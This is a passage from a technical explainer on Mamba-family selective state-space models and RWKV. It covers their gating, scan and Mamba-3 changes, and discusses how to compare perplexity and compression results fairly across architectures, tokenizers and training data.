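Gu and Dao traced the weakness to S4's fixed parameters, which also made it fast. Because the parameters are the same for every token, a layer writes an important name and a filler word into the state with the same weights, and each makes older content fade by the same amount.

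They demonstrated this with a task called selective copying. In ordinary copying, a model reads some tokens and has to repeat them after a fixed delay. A convolution can do that without regard to what the tokens are, using a kernel whose only large weight is at the distance of the delay. In selective copying, the model reads a sequence of 4,096 tokens in which 16 data tokens stand at random positions among noise tokens, and then has to reproduce the data tokens in order. The distance between a token and its copy varies, so no fixed kernel works.

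Gu and Dao trained small two-layer models on the task, placing different layers inside different blocks. One of these was the selective layer used in Mamba.

| Surrounding block | Layer inside it | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | S4 | 18.3 |
| Plain | Selective | 97.0 |
| Mamba | S4 | 56.4 |
| Mamba | Selective | 99.8 |

The Mamba block contains a gate that multiplies the layer's output by a number computed from the current token. The gate helps S4, but not enough, because it acts on one position at a time and does not affect what the state carries from one position to the next. Replacing S4 with the selective layer solves the task almost completely even in the plain block, so S4's fixed parameters caused the failure.

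### Computing the parameters from the current token

Selection means that Δ, B and C are no longer constants. At every token, the layer computes them from that token's vector: B_t and C_t by a matrix multiplication each, and Δ_t by

Δ_t = softplus(z_t) = ln(1 + e^(z_t)),

where z_t is a linear function of the token's vector. The softplus keeps the step size positive. The matrix A remains constant. It acts only through the product ΔA, so a variable Δ already makes the decay variable, and Gu and Dao expected little from varying A as well.

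Their Theorem 1 shows what this does in the simple case of N = 1, A = −1 and B = 1. There the factor on the old state is

e^(−Δ_t) = 1 / (1 + e^(z_t)) = 1 − σ(z_t),

where σ is the sigmoid function. Writing g_t for σ(z_t), the zero-order hold gives

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t.

g_t acts as a gate, like those in an LSTM. When g_t is near 0, the layer keeps its state and the token has little effect. When it is near 1, the layer replaces its state with input from the token. Unlike the LSTM's gates, g_t does not depend on the previous output, so training can still run in parallel.

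For example, in a short sequence, the first and fourth tokens might be relevant, the second and third might be filler, and the fifth might start a new document. The state starts at 0.

| Token | Input x_t | Gate g_t | Step size Δ_t | State h_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 8 | 0.9 | 2.30 | 7.20 |
| Filler | 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 7.18 |
| Filler | −3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 7.08 |
| Related word | 4 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 5.54 |
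| New document | −6 | 0.999 | 6.91 | −5.99 |

The two fillers barely change the state, although their inputs are large. A thousand fillers would still erase most of it at this gate value, but a gate of 0.00001 would preserve it. When the new document begins, the layer keeps only a thousandth of its previous state. If the gate were fixed at 0.5, as in a model without selection, the state after the second filler would be 0.75, with the name contributing 1.00 and the fillers −0.25. Such a model would also carry part of the old document into the new one. Developers often join unrelated documents end to end in training. A Transformer needs a special mask to keep them apart, while a selective model can learn to reset its state.

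The released code differs slightly from this mathematics. In their Mamba-3 paper, Lahoti and colleagues note that the code for both Mamba and Mamba-2 keeps Ā = e^(ΔA) but replaces the zero-order hold's formula for B̄ with ΔB. *TIDES* (2026), a study of how such models handle time, describes the same discrepancy. In the example, the new input's weight would then be Δ_t instead of g_t. The difference is negligible for the fillers, but the name would enter with a weight of 2.30 instead of 0.9, and the new document with 6.91 instead of 0.999. Old content fades exactly as before, so ignoring and resetting still work, but the state is no longer a weighted average of its inputs. A trained model can offset much of this, since it also computes B_t from the token. Lahoti and colleagues later derived the shortcut and named it the exponential-Euler rule.

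### The full layer

A real Mamba layer runs this process in thousands of channels, each with a state of N = 16 numbers. B_t, which determines where an input is written, plays the part of a key, C_t that of a query, and the channel inputs together form a value. In the notation used for RWKV, with one row of the state for each channel, the layer computes

S_t = Γ_t ⊙ S_(t−1) + (Δ_t ⊙ v_t) k_t^T,

y_t = S_t q_t.

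The matrix Γ_t contains a separate decay factor for every entry of the state, whereas RWKV-6 has one for each key channel. But the 16 factors in a channel's row all depend on that channel's single Δ_t. Gu and Dao start the 16 values of A at −1, −2 and so on to −16. With these values and a Δ_t of 0.1, the slowest entry keeps 90 percent of its content and the fastest keeps 20 percent, so each channel retains information over several time spans. A larger Δ_t makes all 16 entries decay faster. Like RWKV-6, Mamba has no delta rule.

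Gu and Dao measured each part's contribution in models with about 350 million parameters. With no selection, perplexity was 10.93. Making only Δ depend on the token lowered it to 9.81, the largest gain from any single parameter, and making Δ, B and C all depend on the token lowered it to 8.71. The total improvement is 0.227 nats, about twice the gap between additive linear attention and a Transformer in Schlag and colleagues' experiment.

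A larger state helped little without selection, because the layer could not control what went into it. When B and C were constant, going from 1 number per channel to 16 lowered perplexity from 9.88 to 9.81. When they depended on the token, the same change lowered it from 9.73 to 8.71 and added about 1 percent to the parameters.

### The scan and the block

Selection rules out the convolution, because an input's weight now depends on every token after it, not only on distance. Mamba instead uses the parallel scan that Martin and Cundy had applied to linear recurrences. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022) had already applied the scan to state-space models with fixed parameters, in a model called S5, but S5 had to use a smaller state.

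Moving data limited the size of the state more than arithmetic did. A layer with 4,096 channels that reads 2,048 tokens produces 8.4 million output numbers, but with N = 16 it computes 134 million state numbers to produce them. A graphics processor has a large main memory and a much smaller, much faster memory next to its arithmetic units. An ordinary program would spend most of its time writing all 134 million state numbers to the main memory and reading them back.

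Gu and Dao's program loads only Δ, A, B, C and the inputs into the fast memory. It carries out the discretisation, the scan and the multiplication by C there, and writes back only the outputs. If a text is too long to fit, the program splits it into pieces and passes the state from one to the next. The backward pass in training also needs the intermediate states, and the program recomputes them, which is faster than storing and fetching them. The scan runs 20 to 40 times as fast as a standard implementation, and is faster than an optimised attention program beyond about 2,000 tokens.

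The scan sits inside a Mamba block, which processes a vector of width D as follows.

1. Two matrices each expand the vector to width 2D, giving a main branch and a gate branch.
2. In the main branch, a short convolution mixes each channel with its values at the last few tokens, and a non-linear function follows.
3. The layer computes Δ_t, B_t and C_t from the result and updates the state.
4. The gate branch, after a non-linear function of its own, multiplies the output channel by channel.
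5. A third matrix reduces the product to width D, and the block adds it to its original input.

The short convolution gives each token some information about its immediate neighbours, as token shift does in RWKV. Mamba has no separate feed-forward network. Each block has about 6D² parameters, nearly all in the three large matrices, so two blocks have about as many as one Transformer layer (attention plus feed-forward). The two blocks' states together hold 64D numbers, almost the same as a layer of RWKV-5 or RWKV-6 and as many as one Transformer layer's full KV cache holds for 32 tokens.

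The choice of layer inside the block seems to affect perplexity much more than the block's arrangement. Gu and Dao's selective layer had a perplexity of 8.95 in the block of an earlier model, H3, and 8.69 in the Mamba block. Replacing the selective layer with S4 raised the Mamba block's perplexity to about 10.5.

### Mamba-2: one decay factor per head

Even with its efficient use of memory, Mamba's scan leaves the fastest part of a graphics processor idle, namely the units that multiply matrices. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, changed the layer so that training could use them. Mamba-2 groups its channels into heads of 64 or 128, and the whole state of a head decays by a single factor α_t between 0 and 1:

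S_t = α_t S_(t−1) + v_t k_t^T,

y_t = S_t q_t.

The step size Δ_t is now part of k_t. This is linear attention with a variable decay, or Gated DeltaNet without the delta rule.

Writing out the recurrence gives each output as a sum over earlier tokens:

y_t = Σ_(i≤t) (α_t α_(t−1) … α_(i+1)) (k_i^T q_t) v_i.

Each value has two weights. One is the match between its key and the current query, as in attention. The other is the product of all the decay factors since that token. For a whole text, one can stack the queries, keys and values as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, and collect the decay products in a matrix M, with zeros for later tokens. Then

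Y = (M ⊙ Q K^T) V,

or, in the letters of state-space models, Y = (M ⊙ C B^T) X. Apart from the missing softmax, this is how a Transformer computes attention, with M in place of the usual mask of ones and zeros. For three tokens with α_2 = 0.5 and α_3 = 0.9, the mask is:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1 |

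Suppose the values are the single numbers 10, 4 and 1, the keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −2), and the third query is (2, 1). The matches with that query are 2, 1 and 0, so the third output is 0.45 × 2 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 × 4 + 0 = 12.6. The recurrence computes the same output from its state, which is (10, 0) after the first token, (5, 4) after the second and (5.5, 1.6) after the third. Applying the query to the third state gives 5.5 × 2 + 1.6 × 1 = 12.6.

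Dao and Gu call this equivalence state space duality. The recurrence and the masked product compute the same function, but the amount of computation grows linearly with the length of the text for the recurrence and quadratically for the masked product. The duality covers only certain kinds of attention, which do not include the softmax attention of ordinary Transformers, so the paper's title overstates the result, as Dao and Gu acknowledge in a footnote.

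A program can use each procedure where it is faster. Mamba-2 trains with the chunked method that Irie and Gershman describe, using the masked product within each chunk and the recurrence only between chunks, so nearly all the work is matrix multiplication. Dao and Gu measured speeds 2 to 8 times that of Mamba's scan and found that the state could be 8 times as large with little slowdown. With 128 numbers per channel instead of 16, the states of two blocks hold as many numbers as a KV cache does for 256 tokens.

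Mamba-2 is less flexible than Mamba because all parts of a head's state must fade at the same rate. Lahoti and colleagues judge that Mamba-2 predicts less well than Mamba when the two generate text at equal speed. In training, though, Mamba-2's larger state can make up for its simpler decay.

Mamba-2 also changes the block, computing Δ_t, B_t and C_t directly from the block's input, at the same time as the two branches. Processors that share a block then need to exchange results only once instead of twice. This matters because communication can take 10 to 20 percent of the time in training a large Transformer. Dao and Gu also added a normalisation step after larger models were unstable in early experiments.

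### Mamba-3: the trapezoidal update

Lahoti and colleagues built Mamba-3 by making three changes to Mamba-2. Their introduction to the model, *Mamba-3 Part 1*, traces all three to classical control theory. Most other recent designs start from linear attention or from a state that is trained as the model processes text, as in the delta rule.

One change concerns discretisation. The rule in the released Mamba code estimates the input's effect during a step from its value at the end of the step. The trapezoidal rule uses both ends, which are the current token and the one before:

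S_t = α_t S_(t−1) + (1 − λ_t) Δ_t α_t v_(t−1) k_(t−1)^T + λ_t Δ_t v_t k_t^T.

The layer computes λ_t, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. When λ_t = 1, the middle term vanishes and the update is the same as Mamba-2's, with Δ_t written separately. When λ_t is near ½, the error in each step shrinks with the cube of Δ_t rather than its square. But Lahoti and colleagues got better results when they did not hold λ_t near ½, so accuracy in solving the differential equation cannot be the main reason for using the rule.

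A more likely reason is that the update mixes neighbouring tokens. Lahoti and colleagues tested this in models with 440 million parameters. Perplexity was 16.68 without the trapezoidal rule or the constant vectors (biases) that Mamba-3 adds to its keys and queries. The trapezoidal rule alone lowered it to 16.49, and the rule and the biases together lowered it to 15.72. Putting back the short convolution of the earlier Mamba blocks then raised it slightly, to 15.85, so Mamba-3 leaves the convolution out.

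*Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules* (Chang, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) examines what λ_t does in trained models. A model trained with λ fixed at ½ has a perplexity of 15.76, almost the same as the 15.72 of a model that learns λ. But resetting λ to ½ in just one early layer of already trained models reduced their accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage by 9 to 20 percentage points.

They found most of the damage in a few heads that remember less than about two tokens. These heads mainly pass the previous token forward, which requires keeping the current token out of their output. Models that learn λ do this by setting λ_t near zero, and a sudden reset lets the current token back into the output. Models with λ fixed from the start instead learn to make the current key and query nearly perpendicular, so that they do not match. The trapezoidal rule thus gives Mamba-3 a convenient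 way to do what token shift does in RWKV, but a model can also learn to do it another way.

### Mamba-3: rotation and more arithmetic per byte

In Mamba and Mamba-2, every decay factor is a positive real number, so it can shrink an entry of the state but not rotate it. S4 used complex numbers, which can do both. Gu and Dao dropped them because they did not help with text. In one comparison with selective layers, the standard complex version had a perplexity of 9.16 and the real one 8.71. Mamba-3 uses complex numbers again, this time to track situations that change step by step. For instance, if the state makes a half-turn at every 1 in a string of bits, its direction records whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.

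Mamba-3 does this without complex arithmetic. It treats the entries of the state in pairs, as points in a plane, and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the current token:

S_t = α_t S_(t−1) R_t^T + Δ_t v_t k_t^T,

where R_t is a matrix made up of two-by-two rotations. (The trapezoidal term is left out here.) Rotating the whole state at every token would be costly, but only the rotation between writing and reading affects the output. The layer can therefore leave the state alone, and turn each key and each query backwards by the total angle so far. If the total was 30 degrees when the layer stored a key and is 100 degrees when a query arrives, the two are 70 degrees apart, exactly as if the stored content had turned by 70 degrees in the meantime. Many Transformers already rotate their keys and queries to mark positions, but by fixed angles per token. What remains of the recurrence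 has a single decay factor per head, so Mamba-2's chunked method still applies.

The remaining change addresses an inefficiency in generating text. For each new token, the processor has to read the whole state from memory but does very little computation with it. Lahoti and colleagues put this at about 2.5 operations per byte, while Nvidia's H100 processor can do about 295 operations per byte when multiplying matrices, so most of its arithmetic units are idle while data is read.

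The multi-input, multi-output version of Mamba-3, or MIMO, uses some of this idle capacity. A head of the basic version writes one key-value pair per token and reads with one query. A MIMO head of rank 4 writes four pairs into the same state and reads with four queries:

S_t = α_t S_(t−1) + Δ_t (v_t^1 k_t^1T + v_t^2 k_t^2T + v_t^3 k_t^3T + v_t^4 k_t^4T),

where the raised numbers 1 to 4 only label the pairs. The state does not grow. For a head with 64 channels and 128 state numbers per channel, Lahoti and colleagues' formulas give 3.4 times as many operations for 11 percent more memory traffic, so each token takes only slightly longer to generate.

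Training does not have the same idle capacity, so the extra arithmetic takes time. Each of the four queries has to read what each of the four keys wrote, and computing every combination separately would take 16 times the work of a basic head. Shorter chunks reduce this to about four times, and in practice Lahoti and colleagues' training program slows down by a factor of two. To limit the extra parameters, the model produces the four values by rescaling a single one with learned factors. The developers offset the remaining increase by narrowing the feed-forward networks, by 6.6 percent in the model with 1.5 billion parameters.

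Unlike the first Mamba, Mamba-3 alternates its recurrent blocks with separate feed-forward layers, in the same arrangement as Meta's Llama models. It also normalises keys and queries, as many current Transformers do.

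## What makes a perplexity comparison between architectures fair?

Perplexity is measured on a particular trained model, so it depends on more than the architecture. The tokenizer, the choice and amount of training text, the length of the passages, the optimiser settings and the quality of the code also affect it. Several of these can change the result by more than the difference between a good Transformer and a good recurrent model.

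### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Two models that predict text equally well can have different perplexities if their tokenizers differ. Suppose each model gives the correct Chinese character a probability of one in a thousand. The first model's tokenizer treats the character as a single token, so its perplexity is 1,000. The second model's tokenizer splits the character into three single-byte tokens, since a Chinese character normally takes up three bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding of text. Each token gets a probability of one in ten, so the second model's perplexity is 10.

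Bits per byte removes this distortion. If L is the loss in nats per token and b is the average number of bytes per token, then

bits per byte = L / (b × ln 2) = log2(perplexity) / b.

Both models in the example need 9.97 bits for three bytes, or 3.32 bits per byte.

Converting perplexity to bits per byte can reverse a ranking. A model with a perplexity of 10 and 4.0 bytes per token has 3.322 / 4.0 = 0.830 bits per byte. A model with a perplexity of 12 and 4.5 bytes per token has 3.585 / 4.5 = 0.797. The second model is better despite its higher perplexity, and would remain better at any perplexity below about 13.3.

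Bits per byte corrects for the unit of measurement but not for all of the tokenizer's other effects. A window of 2,048 tokens covers 8,192 bytes at 4.0 bytes per token and 9,216 at 4.5, so the model with longer tokens can use an eighth more text as context. It is also trained on an eighth more text for the same number of training tokens.

### A compression test on new text

In their RWKV-7 paper, Peng and colleagues compared released models that use different tokenizers. To rule out that a model had seen the test text in training, they collected material that appeared after January 2025: computer science papers, physics papers, Python code, C++ code, English Wikipedia entries, BBC news and fiction from the website Archive of Our Own.

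They measured the compression rate, which is the size of the compressed text as a percentage of the original. A lower rate is better. Arithmetic coding can use a language model's predictions to compress text, using about −log2 p bits for each token to which the model gave probability p. A byte has eight bits, so a rate of 8 percent is 0.64 bits per byte.

The table shows seven of the 17 models with roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 comes from Alibaba and SmolLM2 from the company Hugging Face. Pythia is a series of Transformers from the research group EleutherAI.

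| Model | Type | Training tokens (trillions) | Python code (%) | Fiction (%) | Average of seven sources (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Transformer | 18.0 | 4.42 | 11.76 | 8.06 |
| RWKV-7 1.5B | Recurrent | 5.6 | 5.57 | 10.93 | 8.16 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Transformer | 11.0 | 5.17 | 11.20 | 8.23 |
| RWKV-6 1.5B | Recurrent | 2.5 | 6.06 | 11.09 | 8.49 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | Recurrent | 0.3 | 6.32 | 11.63 | 8.68 |
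| Mamba 1.4B | Recurrent | 0.3 | 6.43 | 11.70 | 8.78 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Transformer | 0.3 | 6.79 | 12.19 | 9.15 |

The averages, in bits per byte, are 0.645 for Qwen2.5, 0.653 for RWKV-7, 0.694 for Mamba-2 and 0.732 for Pythia. RWKV-7 had nearly 19 times as many training tokens as Mamba-2, and Qwen2.5 had more than three times as many as RWKV-7, so these averages don't establish that RWKV-7 is nearly as good a design as the best Transformer or much better than Mamba-2. The results show that RWKV-7 is a good model for its size, but we can't tell from them how much of that comes from the delta rule.

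The same test has continued as a public project, first released as *Jellyfish042/uncheatable_eval* (2024). *UncheatableEval* keeps separate results for different months, which use different text. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, scored 8.06 percent in the RWKV-7 paper but 8.12 percent in a later RWKV table with the same seven kinds of source. That 0.06-point difference is more than half the gap between Qwen2.5 and RWKV-7, so only scores from the same text are comparable.

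New text prevents leakage only for models that finished training before it appeared. LLM-Compressive's *Longitudinal Evaluation of LLMs via Data Compression* instead tests each model on text from every month between 2017 and 2024. If a model compresses recent months worse than older ones, the project treats this as a sign of overfitting.

### Training data and the number of tokens

The ranking in Peng and colleagues' test changes with the kind of text. Qwen2.5 is far ahead of the other 16 models of its size on Python code but 13th on fiction. RWKV-4 is 15th on average but fifth on fiction, where all four versions of RWKV are in the top five.

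The RWKV models' strong results on fiction are more likely to come from training data than from architecture, since the RWKV project's datasets contain many stories and books. If architecture were the cause, we would expect Mamba, whose memory works much like RWKV-6's, to do well on fiction too, but it ranks 12th. We also wouldn't expect RWKV-4, with its tiny state, to do better than Qwen2.5. SmolLM-1.7B and its successor SmolLM2, two Transformers of the same size and nearly the same design, show how much training can matter. They average 8.88 and 8.23 percent, a larger gap than the one between RWKV-7 and Mamba-2.

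RWKV-7 has also improved without a change of architecture. RWKV lists these results for models of about 3 billion parameters, all on the same text:

| Model | Average compression rate (%) |
|---|---|
| RWKV-6, April 2024 | 8.15 |
| RWKV-7, February 2025 | 7.80 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.64 |
| RWKV-7, November 2025 | 7.49 |

The first RWKV-7 model was behind both Transformers, and the November model, after further training on more data, was ahead of both. At four bytes per token, the improvement between the two RWKV-7 models is about 0.07 nats, more than four times Mamba-3's advantage over a Transformer in Lahoti and colleagues' controlled comparison. The gain from RWKV-6 to RWKV-7 was similar, but RWKV-7 had both a new design and 3.1 trillion more training tokens, so the table can't separate their effects.

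### Which RWKV-4 beat Pythia?

At about 3 billion parameters, RWKV-4 has a higher perplexity than Pythia on the Pile. Yet it does better in Peng and colleagues' compression test, with 8.53 percent against Pythia's 8.67. A mix-up over data probably explains this apparent contradiction.

RWKV-4 had more than one version, and RWKV lists both Pile and World models among its older series. According to Cyzone's *RWKV-4 World*, a repost of the developers' description, the World models were trained on parts of the Pile and two other collections, all of Wikipedia, and as much ChatGPT output as the developers could find. They also use a different tokenizer. Peng and colleagues label the model in their test only "RWKV-4 3B", without specifying Pile or World.

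Judging by their scores, both RWKV-4 models are almost certainly World models. The test covers 32 models across both size groups. Seven of them, all Mamba or Pythia models, were trained only on the Pile, and they compress physics and computer science papers about equally well, with differences of at most 0.08 percentage points. Apart from RWKV-4, the other 23 models all do worse on physics, by at least 0.25 points. RWKV-4 also does worse on physics, by 0.37 points at 3 billion parameters and 0.46 at 1.5 billion.

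This is also consistent with the larger model's results, which are worse than Pythia's on both kinds of scientific paper but better on the other five sources, including Wikipedia. The two results concern different models, so they do not conflict. The Pile comparison is better evidence about the architecture because its two models had the same data and tokenizer.

### Newer results

Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* includes RWKV-7 models labelled 31 October 2026. The leaderboard now averages over 14 sources, including JavaScript, biology papers and Wikipedia in other languages, so its averages can't be compared with the earlier ones.

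| Model | Parameters (billions) | Python code (%) | Fiction (%) | Average of 14 sources (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-7 G1, October 2026 | 2.9 | 5.91 | 9.85 | 7.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.0 | 5.61 | 10.57 | 7.46 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 6.25 | 10.33 | 7.69 |
| RWKV-7 G1, October 2026 | 1.5 | 6.41 | 10.36 | 7.99 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 | 6.16 | 11.23 | 8.08 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 6.37 | 11.27 | 8.31 |

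RWKV-7 is now slightly ahead of these Transformers on average, but the Qwen models still do better on code and RWKV-7 on fiction. The leaderboard also has a test with passages of up to 32,000 characters, with a curve fitted to compression rate against parameter count. The four October models, from 1.5 to 13.3 billion parameters, have rates 0.8 to 2.7 percent lower than the curve predicts for their size. The curve doesn't account for how many tokens each model was trained on.

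### Context length

The comparison between RWKV-4 and Pythia on the Pile was not perfectly fair, because RWKV-4 was trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, while Pythia and Mamba were trained on passages of 2,048.

The length of the test passages also matters, because tokens near the start of a passage have little context and are harder to predict. Suppose the first 100 tokens of each passage have a loss one nat higher than the rest. This adds 0.098 nats to the average loss on 1,024-token passages, but only 0.049 on 2,048-token passages. A model tested on the longer passages would then have an advantage of 0.049 nats from passage length alone.

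Testing only on short passages can also hide a recurrent model's weakness in using long context. arankomatsuzaki (2023) compared RWKV at 4,000 tokens with Pythia at 2,000 and concluded that RWKV could not use its full context. The RWKV project's measurements, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, show that the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model stays mostly flat after 1,500 tokens, which a test that stopped at 1,000 tokens would miss.

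A poor result on long texts may be due to a model's training rather than its architecture. Peng and colleagues measured the loss of RWKV-7 models at different positions in books. The loss of the models trained on the Pile kept falling through the text, but the loss of the World models began to rise after about 10,000 tokens. Both groups had trained on passages of about 4,000 tokens. Peng and colleagues suspect that the larger models and dataset led to overfitting to particular lengths, and they found that further training on long texts could correct the problem.

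### Tuning and implementation

Researchers usually know their own design best and tune it the most. The settings that suit it may not suit competing designs, and the choice of settings can have a large effect on training. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, a copy of BlinkDL's training notes, describes a small RWKV-7 model that reached a loss of about 3.27 in 3,200 steps, with separate learning rates for different groups of parameters. It lists an older run at 5,100 steps. The training program may also have changed, so the learning rates may not explain the whole difference, but a comparison that used the older run as the baseline would have underestimated RWKV.

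Small details of a test can also put one architecture at a disadvantage. Peng and colleagues report that RWKV-7 performs worse and may fail to retain the first token if the input lacks the special token that marks a document boundary. They also found that the model's central computation is sensitive to numerical precision.

The RWKV project has objected to a test of associative recall on such grounds. According to the text reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, every architecture in the test except RWKV-7 had a short convolution over four tokens, which helps greatly with this artificial task, while RWKV-7 had only its token shift, which covers two tokens. The project also reported known bugs in the RWKV-7 code that the testers used. The project has an interest in the outcome, but both objections are specific enough to check.

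### Pythia and Transformer++

The choice of Transformer baseline can determine which architecture has the lower perplexity. Pythia is convenient because its models are public, come in many sizes and were trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, as Mamba was. But its recipe is close to the one used for GPT-3 in 2020, and EleutherAI built it mainly to study how models change during training, not to achieve the lowest possible loss.

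Mamba's developers also trained a stronger baseline called Transformer++, which follows Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA. It keeps the standard attention mechanism but marks positions by rotating keys and queries, adds a gate to the feed-forward network, uses a simpler normalisation, omits bias terms and is trained with higher learning rates.

"Mamba: Linear-Time Sequence Modeling with Selective State Spaces" compared the designs on the Pile at sizes from about 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Mamba did better than the GPT-3-style Transformer but only matched Transformer++, which uses a newer recipe. The paper's better-known result, that Mamba matches Transformers of twice its size, comes from comparisons with released models such as Pythia. Much of that apparent advantage therefore reflects the older Transformer recipe those models used. The same applies to Mamba's lead over Pythia in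 the compression test, although the two had the same data, tokenizer and number of training tokens.

### Three meanings of "same size"

Most comparisons match models by parameter count, but when a design rarely uses some of its parameters, the result depends on which ones are counted. Uncheatable Eval lists a "0.1B" RWKV-7 model with DeepEmbed, a component that stores extra vectors for every token in the vocabulary. The model has 1.007 billion parameters in total but uses only a small part of these vectors at each step. Its compression rate is 10.15 percent, where lower is better. That is worse than the 9.32 percent of Gemma 3 1B, a Google Transformer with almost the same total, but much better than the 11.48 percent of SmolLM2-135M, which is closer to the RWKV model's labeled size.

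Matching models by training compute instead of parameter count can change which one wins. By the formula 6ND, the 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model in Peng and colleagues' test took about 5.1 × 10^22 operations to train, and Qwen2.5-1.5B took about 1.7 × 10^23. The Qwen2.5 model closest to RWKV-7 in compute has 0.5 billion parameters and took 5.3 × 10^22 operations. On the current leaderboard, its rate is 1.2 percentage points higher (worse) than that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas RWKV-7 was only 0.1 points behind Qwen2.5-1.5B in the original test. RWKV-7 would therefore very likely beat Qwen2.5 at equal compute, although it loses at equal parameters. The equal-compute comparison somewhat favors RWKV-7, because Alibaba trained the small Qwen model on far more tokens than is compute-optimal.

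Matching models by memory and speed during inference favours recurrent models most. Mamba's developers estimated that a 6.9-billion-parameter Mamba model would generate more text per second than a 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer, so at equal speed the recurrent model could be five times as large. But the estimate assumes the processor handles many texts at once, and a Transformer's KV cache limits how many it can handle. Grouped-query attention reduces Mamba's advantage, and for a single short text the advantage can disappear.

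The memory advantage of recurrent models can reverse in training. For eight passages of 1,024 tokens and a width of 4,096, Peng and colleagues' figures imply 640 MB for an optimised attention program and 1,152 MB for RWKV-7. The more precise version they used to train the World models needs 1,536 MB. But RWKV-7 reads long texts much faster. At 16,000 tokens, it takes 7.9 milliseconds per layer, compared with 33.9 for attention.

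## What perplexities have been published at each model size?

In 2023, Gu and Dao compared the perplexities of Mamba, Pythia and RWKV-4 on the Pile's validation split, which is reserved for testing. The perplexities are directly comparable because all three families share a tokenizer and training data. Results for Mamba-2 were added in 2024. Newer designs have since overtaken all of these models, but the claim that Mamba matches Transformers twice its size is based on these figures.

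### The Pile results of 2023 and 2024

| Parameters | Pythia | RWKV-4 | Mamba | Mamba-2 | Mamba's lead over Pythia (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130–160 million | 29.64 | – | 10.56 | 10.48 | 1.032 |
| 370–410 million | 9.95 | – | 8.28 | 8.21 | 0.184 |
| 0.8–1.0 billion | 7.82 | – | 7.33 | 7.26 | 0.065 |
| 1.3–1.5 billion | 7.51 | 7.70 | 6.80 | 6.66 | 0.099 |
| 2.7–3.0 billion | 6.73 | 7.00 | 6.22 | 6.09 | 0.079 |
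| 6.9–7.4 billion | 6.51 | 6.31 | – | – | – |

Near 1.4 billion parameters, Mamba's log perplexity was 0.099 nats lower than Pythia's. Pythia's log perplexity fell by 0.110 nats when its size roughly doubled from 1.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, so at that rate it would have needed about 1.8 times as many parameters to match Mamba. Mamba's perplexity of 6.80 at 1.4 billion is close to Pythia's 6.73 at 2.8 billion, and Mamba's 6.22 at 2.8 billion is lower than Pythia's 6.51 at 6.9 billion.

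RWKV-4 was 0.025 nats behind Pythia near 1.4 billion parameters and 0.039 nats behind near 2.8 billion. Its training passages were half as long as the others', which could plausibly explain these gaps, but it also had 7 to 8 percent more parameters than Pythia at both sizes. The two designs were close, and these figures are not enough to determine which was better.

At about 7 billion parameters, the order reverses, and RWKV-4's loss is 0.031 nats lower than Pythia's. (Gu and Dao label this model "RWKV-7.4B" for its 7.4 billion parameters; it is not RWKV-7.) But Pythia's result at this size is surprisingly weak. Both families grew by a factor of about 2.5 between the last two rows, yet RWKV-4's loss fell by 0.104 nats and Pythia's by only 0.033. If Pythia's loss had fallen as much, its perplexity would have been about 6.07, still lower than RWKV-4's.

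It isn't clear why Pythia gained so little. The extra parameters did help on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the larger Pythia model's loss was 0.12 nats lower than the smaller one's. The reversal is weak evidence that RWKV-4 overtakes Transformers as it grows, because it comes from a single pair of models at this size.

### The entry of 29.64

Pythia-160M's perplexity of 29.64 is a clear outlier. From the smallest model to the second smallest, loss fell by 0.243 nats for Mamba and 1.092 nats for Pythia. From Pythia's second size to its third, loss fell by 0.241 nats, close to Mamba's first drop. If Pythia's first drop had matched Mamba's, Pythia-160M would have had a perplexity of about 12.7.

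The Mamba paper lists the figure without comment. The Mamba-2 paper lists it too, but all its other Pythia figures also match the Mamba paper's, so the whole column may be a copy rather than a new measurement.

A separate test casts doubt on the idea that Pythia-160M is simply a bad model. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen, 2024) compares how well different kinds of language model predict people's reading times and brain responses to unexpected words. It also reports the perplexity of 14 Pythia, RWKV-4 and Mamba models on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The results are shown in a graph and are calculated per word, which gives higher numbers than calculating per token.

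At the smallest size, Pythia and RWKV-4 had the same perplexity. Perplexities of 12.7 and 29.64 differ by 0.85 nats per token. If Pythia-160M were that much worse than expected on all text, its perplexity would be more than twice that of a normal model of its size. RWKV-4's smallest model would then need the same defect, which seems unlikely.

On LAMBADA, however, Pythia-160M's perplexity is 38.10, compared with 16.07 for the smallest Mamba, a gap of 0.86 nats. At the next size the gap is only 0.29 nats. Pythia-160M may have a real weakness that affects some kinds of text and not others, or the Pile figure may be wrong and the model may also have an ordinary weakness on LAMBADA. The published numbers aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

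Whatever the cause, the entry should be left out of any trend estimate, because it makes Mamba's lead over Pythia seem to shrink from 1.03 nats to 0.08 as the models grow. Without it, the lead falls unevenly from 0.18 to 0.08. The dip to 0.065 in the third row is at least partly due to unequal model sizes, since Michaelov and colleagues list 793 million parameters for Mamba in that row and 1,012 million for Pythia.

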